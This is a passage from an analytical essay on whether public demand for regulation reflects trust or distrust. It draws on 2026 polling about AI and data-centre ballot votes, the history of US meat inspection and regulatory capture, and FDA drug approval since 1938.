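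The USC survey shows that many people want more regulation but do not trust the government. In it, 78% of Americans said the government was doing too little to regulate data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services, and 59% said they did not trust the national government at all to do what is best for society. At least 37% must therefore have given both answers. Another question found that 71% had no trust at all in big technology companies, so at least 30% had no trust at all in either the government or the companies.

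One possible explanation is that people want someone other than politicians or firms to regulate AI. When Navigator asked people to pick the three entities they would most trust to do so, 48% picked independent experts outside government and industry, 33% a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration, 21% AI companies and 21% an international organisation, while 17% trusted nobody on the list. Fathom's respondents also trusted independent experts and nonprofits more than politicians or technology companies.

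This fits the polls quite well, and it might explain why Lundgren and Tallberg found that people cared so little about who writes the rules. Their proposals offered only governments or firms as rule-makers, so someone who wanted neither had little reason to prefer one over the other.

But "independent experts" sounds as good as "regulation", and the phrase doesn't specify who would appoint the experts or what they could do to a company that ignored them. Experts can't fine a company or ban a product unless politicians pass a law that lets them. More than half of Navigator's respondents didn't choose the experts, even though they had three picks.

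Gallup's questions are more informative because they separate writing the rules from testing the products. For testing, 72% wanted independent experts, 48% the government and 37% each company. For writing rules, 54% wanted the government and 53% wanted companies to agree on shared rules, while only 16% would let each company write its own. Respondents could evidently pick more than one option. Many people seem to want the government involved in writing the rules and independent experts to test the products.

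People don't seem to want to get rid of the government. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters want a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, though the word "bipartisan" probably accounts for some of that support. *The AI Safety Majority*, by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that wants binding standards, reports that only 16% would bar the states from regulating AI. So people may want public power that is kept at some distance from the politicians they dislike.

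People also compare the institutions they distrust. The USC figures of 59% and 71% fit Aghion and colleagues' view that people think business is worse than government. Pew found the opposite order, but it asked whether the government could regulate effectively, while USC asked who would act in society's interest.

Lundgren and Tallberg found no relationship between trusting the government and wanting AI regulated. A sceptic could say that if people had thought their answers through, their support for regulation would depend on their view of the government. I find it more natural to read the result as showing that people want a problem dealt with but haven't decided who should do it. Someone can want a leaking roof repaired without trusting any builder in town. Most people do lack a worked-out plan for regulating AI, but it doesn't follow that they would be just as happy with no regulation.

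### How much AI matters to voters

Salience is how much weight an issue has when people decide something, such as how to vote. People can hold a sincere view on an issue that has low salience for them. Most people would probably prefer better street lighting in their town, but few would change their vote for it.

AI has usually ranked low on lists of priorities. In October 2026, 21% of Navigator's respondents put it among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to work on, compared with 61% for inflation and the cost of living, 44% for jobs and the economy, and 41% for healthcare. But crime and taxes also scored 21%, and that doesn't mean American politicians can ignore taxes. AI had scored only 7% in December 2025 and 11% in August.

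Surveys around the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 gave very different answers about how much AI and data centres mattered to voters. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes Brent Buchanan, head of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, who found that AI came last among the factors driving people's votes, at 1%. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an NBC poll in which 3% named AI data centres as the most important issue, and exit polls in which a majority called them a crucial or major factor in their vote.

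These results conflict less than they seem to, because the polls asked different questions. Cygnal and NBC made respondents choose among issues, so anyone worried about prices would not pick AI. The exit polls let people call as many things major factors as they liked, so naming AI didn't mean leaving out another issue. The 50%-plus figure therefore has the same weakness that the sceptic finds in polls about regulation. The low figures better indicate how many votes AI changed. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) also concluded that AI didn't decide votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

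Candidates' results don't settle the question either. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had taken a hard line on data centres. But Reason reports that Democrats who advertised on the subject tended to do worse than those who didn't. Its explanation is that candidates in both parties had turned against data centres, so attacking them no longer set anyone apart. That's possible, but Democrats in difficult races may also have been more willing to campaign on the subject.

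These opinions still have some value despite their low salience. Cygnal's respondents also named AI companies and data centres among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on, alongside health insurers and drug companies. Verasight, a polling firm that checked its respondents against voter files, found that voters favoured AI regulation more than non-voters did. Only 12% of the public wants less regulation, so a politician who votes for AI rules may win few votes but won't lose many either.

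### Voting on data centres

On the same day, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres. *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that the side against development won 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centres and other developments, though Reason counts two exceptions. The measures that passed included five complete bans and twelve partial ones. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) counts 21 measures in Ohio alone.

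These votes are a better test of acquiescence, the tendency to say yes to whatever is asked, than anything in the polls. In 27 places voters approved a limit on data centres or a statement against them, and in 13 others they rejected a proposal that would have supported or helped construction. People who like saying yes would have approved both kinds of proposal.

By voting against a data centre, a town could also give up the jobs, investment and property tax it can bring. Any one voter has little chance of deciding the result, and some of the measures were only advisory. But many were binding, and voters had usually been able to hear both sides.

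Such measures tend to appear where there is already a dispute, so 40 out of 41 isn't an estimate of national opinion. National polls are less lopsided. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes a CNBC poll in which 63% of voters opposed an AI data centre near their home and 13% supported one. Politico's *Poll* (2026) found that opposition to a data centre within three miles rose from 28% in January to 50% in October. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

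It is much less clear whether the votes reflect views on AI safety. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, connects the results with anger over utility bills and pollution, and Trapnell lists worries about water, electricity, land and noise. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026), in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, report an AP-NORC poll in which 53% were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. A voter could have all of these worries without having an opinion on whether anyone should test a chatbot before its release.

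In the CNBC poll, nearly 55% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on rules, and 27% wanted a pause. Only 29% of the same group would support a data centre within ten miles of their home, while 40% would oppose it. Many of them evidently want AI development to continue but don't want a data centre near their home.

Wider fears about AI probably added some votes against data centres. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who spoke at the event Mills describes, thought that anxiety about AI affected how people saw the buildings, though he also took the complaints about bills and water seriously. In Buchanan's focus groups, some people wondered whether data centres would bring more surveillance, and others called them "soulless" places where nobody works. Buchanan told them that data centres also run satellite navigation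 and Netflix, but this changed few minds because those services already worked well enough. AI was not the main concern for people who would oppose a data centre even for those services.

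## Food: whether inspection served the public or the meat packers

A fifth view is that firms themselves seek regulation because it protects them from competitors, and that the public's wish for safety gives politicians a respectable reason to grant it. If so, people who ask for technology firms to be regulated may help the largest of them, and AI companies' calls for licensing deserve suspicion.

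Both sides of this argument cite American meat inspection. Many historians say the Meat Inspection Act of 1906 protected the public from filthy factories, while critics of regulation say it favoured the biggest meat companies.

### Regulatory capture and rivals' costs

The economist George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. He reasoned that every industry can gain from influencing the state, because the state can forbid, compel, tax and pay. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though it's now the usual name for his idea.

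Industries tend to win contests over regulation because their gains are concentrated and everyone else's losses are spread thinly. Suppose a rule costs each of 80 million people 50 cents a year and passes the money to four companies. Each company gains $10 million a year, enough to pay for a lot of lobbying, while hardly anyone will write to a politician about 50 cents.

A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more per unit sold. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Suppose a new hygiene rule costs every meat plant $5,000 a year. A plant that sells 50 million pounds of meat pays a hundredth of a cent per pound, but a plant that sells 250,000 pounds pays two cents. If customers still need the small plants' meat, the price has to rise by about two cents a pound to keep them open, and the large plant collects about an extra $1 million a year.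 If the small plants close, the large plant takes their customers.

The same rule could help the small plants if buyers valued inspection enough to pay more for it. At three cents more per pound, a small plant would come out a cent ahead. Large firms may gain either way, so their support for a rule doesn't show whether it's a racket or a useful guarantee.

Economists have since softened the claim in Stigler's 1971 article. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's view that rules can make people safer and still favour large firms. His examples include the American banking reforms of 2010, which aimed to make banks safer but whose compliance costs led many small banks to leave the business.

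### European bans and the first inspection laws

By the 1880s three Chicago companies, Armour, Swift and Morris, were slaughtering cattle themselves and sending the carcasses east in refrigerated railway cars. This was cheaper than the older practice of shipping live cattle by rail to butchers in eastern cities. Critics called the companies the Beef Trust. Retail meat prices fell by 6% to 8% a year between 1883 and 1889, according to *Playing the Defense* (Newman, 2024), the fullest recent version of the argument that inspection served the packers. Newman is a fellow of the Mises Institute, which promotes free markets.

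Eastern butchers fought back by calling Chicago meat diseased. In 1889 they lobbied twenty state legislatures to require inspection before slaughter, which would have kept out carcasses from Chicago. The small firms were trying to raise the costs of the large ones. Several states banned the meat until the Supreme Court overturned their laws in 1890. *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection* (Libecap, 1991) traces the federal inspection law of 1891 partly to the same butchers and to farmers who disliked selling their cattle to a few powerful buyers.

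The packers themselves wanted inspection so they could regain European markets. Between 1879 and 1881 Germany and other European countries banned American pork, citing hog cholera and trichinosis, a disease people catch from worms in undercooked pork. American meat exports fell from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million in 1882. Newman suspects the bans were mainly meant to protect European farmers, and notes that the parts of Germany without compulsory inspection had a death toll from trichinosis similar to America's. Whatever the motive, the packers couldn't get the bans lifted by vouching for their own pork.

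Congress passed a law on inspecting meat exports in August 1890. Farrington, a senior official of the Bureau of Animal Industry, which ran the inspections, called the law a commercial measure rather than a sanitary one in a 1908 paper, *The Need of State and Municipal Meat Inspection to Supplement Federal Inspection*. Port inspections would have disrupted the packers' business, and Armour's lobbyist had persuaded Congress to drop a requirement for them.

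Germany kept its ban because the existing law didn't cover animal carcasses, so in March 1891 Congress provided for inspection before and after slaughter. The new law also let inspectors certify meat going to other states, and taxpayers paid for all of it. Several countries then lifted their bans, and exports recovered from $59 million in 1889 to $114 million in 1900.

This is close to what the backstop view would predict, since foreign buyers wouldn't take the packers' word but did accept a government's. Newman reports that the certificate also let the packers charge an eighth to a quarter of a cent more at home, presumably per pound. At a quarter of a cent, a plant facing the $5,000 rule in the earlier example would need to sell two million pounds a year to break even, so large plants could profit from the premium while the cost of the rule still ruined small ones.

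Inspection also cost the packers money, because they bore the loss when inspectors condemned a diseased animal, while uninspected competitors could sell theirs. Newman admits that the Chicago packers secretly sold some condemned meat to Americans until Congress made this a crime in 1895. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that they needed no inspector to keep their products safe.

### *The Jungle* and the fight over who would pay

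Upton Sinclair, a young socialist novelist, went to Chicago in 1904 to write about the poverty of meat workers. A few pages of his novel *The Jungle*, published in February 1906, describe the meat itself, with poisoned rats going into the hoppers and workers falling into vats of lard. Readers remembered those pages and ignored the book's socialism. Sinclair said, "I aimed at the public's heart, and by accident I hit it in the ..."

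According to Wade (1991), in *The Problem with Classroom Use of Upton Sinclair's The Jungle*, much of what Sinclair wrote about the meat was exaggerated or false. Sinclair told an interviewer that he had been inside the plants three times, once on an ordinary guided tour. President Theodore Roosevelt sent two teams to check his claims. Officials from the Department of Agriculture visited 18 plants that had federal inspectors and found good, fair and bad conditions, often in the same building. The three plants they visited that had no inspectors were generally unsanitary throughout.

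The second team, Charles Neill and James Reynolds, reported dirty tables and badly ventilated rooms, but told Congress that their criticisms applied only to canned and preserved meat. Roosevelt published their report but withheld the milder reports until a House committee made him release them.

By then few people were weighing reports against each other. Wade quotes the *Outlook*, a magazine of the time, which argued that only federal legislation could calm the public's suspicions, even if they were unfounded. The companies could hardly have calmed those suspicions alone, because people doubted their honesty.

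In May 1906 the Senate passed a bill by Albert Beveridge of Indiana. It required inspection of all meat sold to other states or abroad and government standards of cleanliness, and it made the packers pay. The packers' allies on the House Agriculture Committee worked with Swift and Morris on a replacement that put the cost back on taxpayers. Thomas Wilson of Morris told the committee that the government could send as many inspectors as it wanted, "provided we do not have to pay for them." He also complained that small firms without inspectors had no meat condemned, and he wanted Congress to end that advantage.

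Roosevelt made a threat of his own in his message to Congress, printed in *Conditions in Chicago Stock Yards*. Without a law covering every stage of preparation, he would withhold inspection labels from canned meat. The threat had force because the packers had used those labels to sell their products for 15 years. They accepted wider inspection and stricter hygiene rules, the Senate gave way on payment, and Roosevelt signed the law on 30 June.

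Newman counts free inspection as a privilege for the packers, and they fought for it, but the sum was small. The government spent $2,159,474 on inspection in the year to June 1907, and inspectors oversaw the slaughter of about 52.8 million animals in 1907, which comes to roughly four cents each.

The fight over payment also doesn't fit very well with the theory that packers wanted inspection to raise their rivals' costs. If each plant had to pay for its own inspector, the cost per animal would be much higher in a small plant than in a large one, so packers who mainly wanted to hurt small competitors should have welcomed the charge. The packers seem to have wanted the government's guarantee without having to pay for it.

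### Whether meat sales halved

Popular accounts often say that *The Jungle* cut meat sales in half and so forced the packers to accept regulation. FEE, a free-market organisation, makes the narrower claim that foreign purchases fell by half.

The export figures in Newman's article don't support either version. American meat exports were worth $115 million in 1906, about the same as in 1900, and fell 41% to $68 million by 1914. The new law was in force for nearly all of those eight years. Yearly totals might not show a sharp drop that lasted a few months, but if exports had halved and stayed there, they would have been near $57 million, below even the 1914 figure. Exports did fall by almost half in one year, 1882, after the European bans.

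Newman says sales also sank at home, but he gives no figure. Armour's profits in 1906 were 6% of its net worth, which would be surprising for a company that had just lost half its customers. Barkan (1985), in *Industry invites regulation*, concludes that most food and drug industries planned for the 1906 laws in the hope of reviving weak markets at home and abroad. So a loss of confidence probably cost the packers money, but far less than the popular story suggests.

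The law didn't restore exports either. They fell until the First World War. This is some evidence against the backstop account, though the value of exports also depends on how much meat a growing population eats at home. Marc Law's finding about the state food laws is better evidence that rules can increase demand.

### Who wanted the food laws

Roosevelt signed the Pure Food and Drug Act on the same day as the meat law. It banned mislabelled and adulterated food and drugs from trade between states. Firms had been fighting over such a law for years. Companies that made baking powder with cream of tartar wanted wording that would hurt cheaper powder made with alum. Distillers of straight whiskey wanted labels that would show blended whiskey was a mixture, and the blenders organised to stop them.

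*The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap, 2006) uses Senate votes to test which groups got their way. It compares a 1903 vote on whether to consider a similar bill with the February 1906 vote on the final bill, controlling for each senator's party and ideology. The share of senators voting yes rose from 32% in 1903 to 71% in 1906. Senators from the four states that made straight whiskey were about 42 percentage points more likely than others to vote yes in 1903 and 39 points more likely in 1906. This supports the capture account, because these distillers wanted the law to hurt a cheaper competitor.

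Organised consumers mattered too. Law and Libecap measured their strength in each state by the dues paid to the Women's Christian Temperance Union, which campaigned for food and drug laws. In states where dues were one standard deviation higher, senators were about 5 percentage points more likely to vote yes in 1903, which could easily be chance, and about 15 points more likely in 1906, which probably wasn't. Law and Libecap attribute the increase to journalists' attacks on quack medicines between the two votes. That's plausible, but the estimates are so imprecise that the increase itself could be chance.

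*The Jungle* can explain little of this vote, because it came out the same month. The articles Law and Libecap have in mind began in *Collier's* magazine in October 1905. The novel mainly affected the meat law four months later.

The firms that lobbied for the food law gained less than they expected. Harvey Wiley, the government chemist who first enforced it, favoured straight whiskey and foods without preservatives, but he resigned in 1912 and his successors did not share these preferences. His bureau was too small to prosecute many companies, so it often helped them improve their products instead, and it put up few barriers to new competitors. At most, the distillers had captured Wiley himself, and they lost that influence when he resigned.

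### Small firms, prices and safety

Both accounts predict that the big packers would accept inspection. They differ about what should have happened next:

| | If the packers captured the law | If the law worked as a backstop | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firms | Costs force many out | Many gain a guarantee they lacked | Inspected plants rose from 163 to 708 in a year, but interstate packers reportedly fell from 923 to 300 by 1910 |
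| Prices | Rise because competition falls | Rise only by the cost of better meat | Rose, but they were already rising before 1906 |
| Safety | Hardly changes | Improves where inspectors work | Inspectors condemned diseased animals, and some butchers took theirs elsewhere |

The figures on small firms seem to conflict. Newman, relying mainly on the trade press, reports that the number of packers fell from 923 to 300, while Farrington's official count shows the number of plants rising from 163 to 708. Both could be right, since one company could own several plants and a small packer could stop selling to other states. The Department of Agriculture refused inspectors to some firms it thought too small to be worth the expense, and those firms lost their interstate trade.

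Even so, the law can't have helped only the largest packers. Inspection spending averaged about $4,700 per plant before the law passed. The 545 plants added in the first year cost only about $2,500 each to inspect, which suggests that most were smaller. They now had the same government stamp as Armour, at taxpayers' expense.

The law also left the smallest competitors alone, since it exempted retail butchers and didn't cover meat sold within a single state. By Farrington's estimate, butchers outside federal inspection killed about 26 million animals in 1907, a third of all those slaughtered for sale. A law meant to destroy the Beef Trust's small rivals would have been badly designed if it missed so many of them, though limits on federal power may explain the gap better than the packers' intentions.

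The evidence on prices is even weaker. Newman cites an industry estimate that the law added three to five cents to a pound of meat, about a quarter of the price, but the industry had a strong incentive to blame the law for high prices. Condemning meat could have raised prices that much on its own only if inspectors had destroyed about a quarter of all the meat, and inspection itself cost four cents an animal. Small packers had to rebuild their plants, but Newman also says that cattle were scarce and the population was growing before 1906, which could also have raised prices.

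Slaughterhouses without federal inspectors compared badly on safety. Indiana's board of health examined 327 of them, and only 23 met the state's standards. In one large eastern city, three inspectors, all former butchers, covered 275 slaughterhouses that killed nearly two million animals a year. A butcher there said people brought him their sick cattle because federal inspectors would have condemned the animals. Farrington wanted more inspection and probably chose unusually bad examples, but the butcher's remark suggests that federal inspectors did stop diseased meat, and that some of it then went to local customers.

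Law (2024), in *Understanding the Rise of Regulation during the Progressive Era*, reports larger benefits from the Bureau of Animal Industry's work on livestock disease. The economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode estimated that eliminating Texas fever, a cattle disease, brought benefits worth 9 to 20 times the cost. But Texas fever doesn't endanger people, so that figure shows that the bureau helped farmers, not that its inspectors made meat safer. Olmstead and Rhode also found that the major packers often sold diseased meat despite their large investments in their businesses, which is more relevant to meat safety.

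Law argues that a rule can favour large firms and still help consumers, and the meat law seems to have done both. The packers shaped it, and it probably drove some small firms out of interstate trade. But it also brought hundreds more plants under inspection, which protected their customers in a way that the packers' reputation had not. Newman himself concludes that the packers never lobbied for a government-enforced cartel and mostly tried to soften other people's proposals.

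### Trust in producers, shops and regulators

Shoppers in 1906 already divided their trust among several parties. Food companies such as Heinz and Swift had built national brands, and grocery chains such as A&P and Kroger had grown partly by assuring customers of quality. This wasn't enough because, as a congressman had explained in 1885, a buyer cheated with a paper-soled shoe finds out by wearing it and can punish the seller, but only scientific inspection reveals many kinds of adulterated food. People can therefore judge a shop by its prices and the freshness of its food, and a brand by its taste, but they have to rely on someone with a laboratory to detect disease.

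The public also needs food inspectors to be on its side. In Britain, the Ministry of Agriculture was responsible for both the farming industry and food safety when bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, spread through the country's cattle. Ministers insisted for years that beef was safe. In 1990 one of them, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of the press. In March 1996 the government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle. Nobody needed to bribe the ministry to defend beef, because protecting beef farmers was part of its job.

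In April 2000 the government gave responsibility for food safety to a new Food Standards Agency, which has no duty to promote farming and can publish its advice to ministers. Separating food safety from the promotion of farming didn't remove doubts about the government's motives. In the 2002 British survey on risk, people trusted government scientists much less than university scientists on GM food. But they trusted the Health and Safety Executive highly at about the same time, so people can trust a public body more than the government that created it.

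The U.S. Department of Agriculture still both inspects meat and promotes American farm products. In 1907, its inspectors stamped their approval on carcasses in purple ink.

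## Drugs: relying on products from an industry people distrust

Most people think badly of drug companies, whereas shoppers in 1906 liked the meat packers' brands, so medicines are a harder test of whether a regulator can make up for a lack of trust in firms.

### An unpopular industry with steady customers

In August 2025, 28% of Americans viewed the pharmaceutical industry positively and 58% negatively, according to Gallup figures reported by EMARKETER (2025). Only the federal government did worse among the 25 sectors in Gallup's *Farming, Computer, Restaurant Industries Lead U.S. Ratings*. The drug industry's ratings were almost the same in Gallup's 2019 poll, at 27% positive and 58% negative, even though the industry developed Covid-19 vaccines between the two polls. The computer industry was far more popular in 2025, at 59% positive, but it led the declines in Gallup's September 2026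 ratings, carried by Targeted News Service.

Most Americans take the industry's products anyway. In polls by KFF, a nonpartisan health research organisation, about six in ten adults say they take at least one prescription drug, and about a quarter take four or more.

People seem to complain less about whether the pills work than about drug prices and companies' motives. KFF's *Health Tracking Poll March 2026* (2026) found that 59% worried about affording prescription drugs, up from 44% in 2018. Another KFF poll found that most people don't trust drug companies to act in the public's interest. This is close to the view that people trust products but not the firms that make them, except that few patients can judge a medicine by using it. For example, someone whose blood pressure pills do nothing will usually feel fine.

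Many patients also have little choice. A person with type 1 diabetes needs insulin whatever they think of the companies that make it. So people who take drugs from an industry they distrust aren't necessarily relying on the regulator. They may be relying on their doctor, or may just need the drug.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 law

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an early and effective drug against bacterial infections, as a liquid. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but not its safety, which no law required it to test. More than 100 people died, many of them children.

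The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could legally seize the medicine only because Massengill had called it an "elixir" rather than a "solution". An elixir contains alcohol and this one didn't, so Massengill had broken the 1906 law against mislabelling. Inspectors recovered nearly all of the 240 gallons the company had made, and the few gallons that patients drank caused all the deaths.

Patients had trusted their doctors, and the doctors had trusted a drug they knew worked as a tablet. Neither could tell that the solvent was poisonous, and Massengill's good reputation didn't protect anyone because the company didn't know either.

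Congress had been arguing over a new food and drug law since 1933, and the deaths helped it pass. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a company had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The agency normally had 60 days to object, and if it did nothing, the company could start selling the drug.

### Frances Kelsey and the 1962 law

In September 1960 the drug company Richardson-Merrell applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany and Britain. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier. As a student she had helped study the poison in Elixir Sulfanilamide.

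Kelsey thought the evidence was thin, so she told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day clock. She did this each time it resubmitted without enough evidence. She noticed a report of nerve damage in British patients and asked whether the drug could also harm a fetus. The company complained to her superiors. In November 1961 the German manufacturer withdrew thalidomide, after doctors linked it to missing or shortened limbs in newborns. The drug harmed roughly 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA identified 17 in the United States, partly because Richardson-Merrell had already given the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors to try on patients.

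Senator Estes Kefauver had meanwhile spent more than two years on a bill that was largely about high drug prices. It was in trouble until the *Washington Post* published Kelsey's story in July 1962. By October Congress had passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which left out Kefauver's main price measures but required much stricter testing. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, using "adequate and well-controlled investigations". The FDA also had to approve each drug explicitly, so a company could no longer sell one just because the agency had not acted in time.

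The new law didn't match the disaster very well. Thalidomide worked as a sedative but wasn't safe, and the 1938 law already covered safety. The new law also left alone the prices that had started the argument. Since 1962 the FDA has vouched for what drugs do but not for what companies charge, which may be one reason people can rely on the drugs and still resent the industry.

### What a company has to show

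The company pays for the trials and runs them, but it doesn't have the last word on what they prove.

| Stage | Who takes part | What the company has to show | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before human trials | Cells and animals | The drug is safe enough to try in people | The FDA, which has 30 days to stop the trial, and an ethics board |
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 people, usually healthy | How the body handles the drug and what doses people tolerate | The company decides whether to go on, and the FDA can halt the work |
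| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Early signs that it works, a suitable dose, common side effects | As in phase 1 |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | It works in controlled trials, and the benefits outweigh the risks | FDA doctors and statisticians, sometimes with advice from outside experts |
| After approval | Everyone who takes it | No serious rare or delayed harm | The FDA, using reports from companies, doctors and patients |

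Most drugs that enter human trials never reach the FDA's final decision on approval. The FDA estimates that about 70% of drugs move on from phase 1, 33% from phase 2 and 25% to 30% from phase 3, so six or seven of every 100 get through all three. Companies drop many of the others themselves because they can see that the evidence won't be good enough.

The FDA has traditionally wanted two successful phase 3 trials, though it can accept one with other supporting evidence. By the usual statistical standard, a drug that does nothing has a 1 in 40 chance of looking beneficial in one trial and a 1 in 1,600 chance of looking beneficial in both of two independent trials. The second trial therefore greatly reduces the risk of approving a useless drug, but because two large trials can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, it also discourages companies from testing some useful ones.

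### The agency's own reputation

Patients don't read trial reports. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA, Carpenter argues that people came to rely on the agency's reputation instead. He means its reputation with several audiences, including doctors, scientists, drug companies, Congress and the public, each of which had its own reasons to care whether the FDA was expert, careful, fair and on the side of patients.

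In Carpenter's account, this reputation gave the agency more power than its legal authority alone did. Kelsey became a national heroine, and President Kennedy gave her a medal. Companies dropped weak drugs because they expected the FDA to reject them. The FDA's terms for the phases of a trial became standard in drug research, even in countries where it has no authority. Approval also became commercially valuable, since a doctor who had never heard of a small manufacturer could still prescribe its drug.

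Carpenter writes in *Confidence Games* (2010) that regulation in some sense "creates the very possibility of marketplaces". That's hard to accept as stated. Americans bought plenty of medicine before 1938, much of it worthless, so a market can exist without a regulator. His evidence better supports the narrower claim that approval lets people rely on new drugs from companies they don't know. But a history of one agency can't show how much of this confidence medical journals and doctors' associations would have created on their own.

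A reputation for protecting people can also make an agency too cautious. When it approves a harmful drug, the victims can be identified and their families can testify to Congress, but people who die waiting for a good drug it has delayed usually don't know that the drug could have saved them.

### Peltzman's case against the 1962 law

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the cost of this caution in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, which is still the best-known criticism of the 1962 law.

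Peltzman built a statistical model of the number of new drugs that reached the American market each year from 1948 to 1962. Its most important variable was the size of the prescription market two years earlier. The model fitted those years well, and he used it to estimate how many new drugs would have arrived each year after 1962 if the law hadn't changed. The estimate was about 41, close to the earlier average of 40, but the actual average was 16.

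Losing 25 drugs a year might not matter if they were useless, so Peltzman looked at sales. He reasoned that doctors learn from experience and stop prescribing drugs that don't work. If many of the drugs introduced before 1962 had been ineffective, their sales should have fallen faster than those of drugs introduced later. He found little sign of this, and concluded that the law had reduced patients' waste only slightly while depriving them of many useful drugs. He put the net loss at roughly $250 million to $350 million a year and compared it to a tax of 5% to 10% on Americans' drug purchases.

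The weakest assumption is that doctors find out what works. Most patients with a cold or a sore back get better whatever they take, and a doctor who prescribed a drug tends to credit it for the recovery. The FDA reviewed the drugs it had allowed onto the market between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products (31%) ineffective. Doctors had kept prescribing many of them for years, so sales were a poor guide to whether a drug worked.

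But this reply only partly answers the objection. Even if 31% of the 25 missing drugs would also have been useless, about 17 effective drugs would still be lost each year, assuming Peltzman's prediction of 41 new drugs is right.

It may be too high. Carpenter points out that FDA officials were already rejecting drugs for lack of effectiveness in the 1950s, so the practice didn't begin with the 1962 law. New drugs were also becoming rarer in other countries. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had introduced safety checks after thalidomide but didn't yet require proof of effectiveness. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If Britain is a fair guide to what would have happened anyway, the American law roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug.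 That is still a large effect, though much smaller than a simple comparison of before and after 1962 suggests.

Defenders of the FDA also argued that the number of important new drugs had hardly changed and that most of the drugs lost were near-copies of existing ones. But the agency itself decided which drugs counted as important, and a near-copy can still help patients who can't tolerate the original and give the original some competition on price.

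The harm from delay is easier to see in particular drugs. In the 1970s William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, showed that many medicines reached Britain years before the United States, and estimated that one of them, the heart drug practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Practolol damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal linings, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. But Wardell was right about the type of drug, because other beta blockers do prevent deaths after heart attacks. The FDA didn't approve one for that purpose until 1981.

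Some of the delay came from understaffing rather than the standard of proof. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, and decisions came much faster. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster reviews saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that any unsafe drugs let through caused the loss of at most 56,000. An understaffed regulator can therefore do a lot of harm that a better-funded one with the same rules would avoid.

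Peltzman argues mostly that drug approval cost Americans too much. Even if he is right, they may still have relied on the confidence it gave them.

### Falling confidence in the agencies

The United States has provided a rough test of that reliance since early 2025. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. became health secretary in February 2025, several senior officials have since left the health agencies, and public confidence in the agencies has fallen. Drugs still need approval before they can be sold. If people take medicines because they trust the FDA, they should now be more reluctant to take them.

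The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asks Americans whether various sources give them trustworthy public health information, and AP-NORC (2026) asks about information from the federal government.

| What people trust | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 73% | 59% |
| The FDA, "very confident" only (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 23% | 11% |
| Their own doctor or other provider (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 88% | 87% |
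| Federal information on health care, a great deal or quite a bit (AP-NORC) | 26% | 16% |

Other pollsters found much the same. In mid-2026, KFF (2026) reported that 51% trusted the FDA for reliable health information and 86% trusted their own doctor. In Gallup's *Americans' Job Ratings of Six Key U.S. Agencies Worsen* (2025), the FDA's job rating fell seven points to a record low. Most of these questions are about information or general performance, and someone could doubt the FDA's advice but still trust its decisions on drugs. The question closest to drug approval is from a spring 2025 KFF poll, in which fewer than half of Americans had confidence in federal health agencies' ability to regulate prescription drugs, according to WYDaily's *Nonpartisan Poll Finds ‘Remarkably Low’ Trust in Federal Health Agencies* (2025).

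The national figures combine opposite movements in the two parties. AP-NORC found that the share of Democrats with at least moderate trust in federal information fell from 72% to 41%, while among Republicans it rose from 26% to 49%. If the backstop view is right, Democrats should have become warier of medicines and Republicans less wary.

### Doctors, firms or neither

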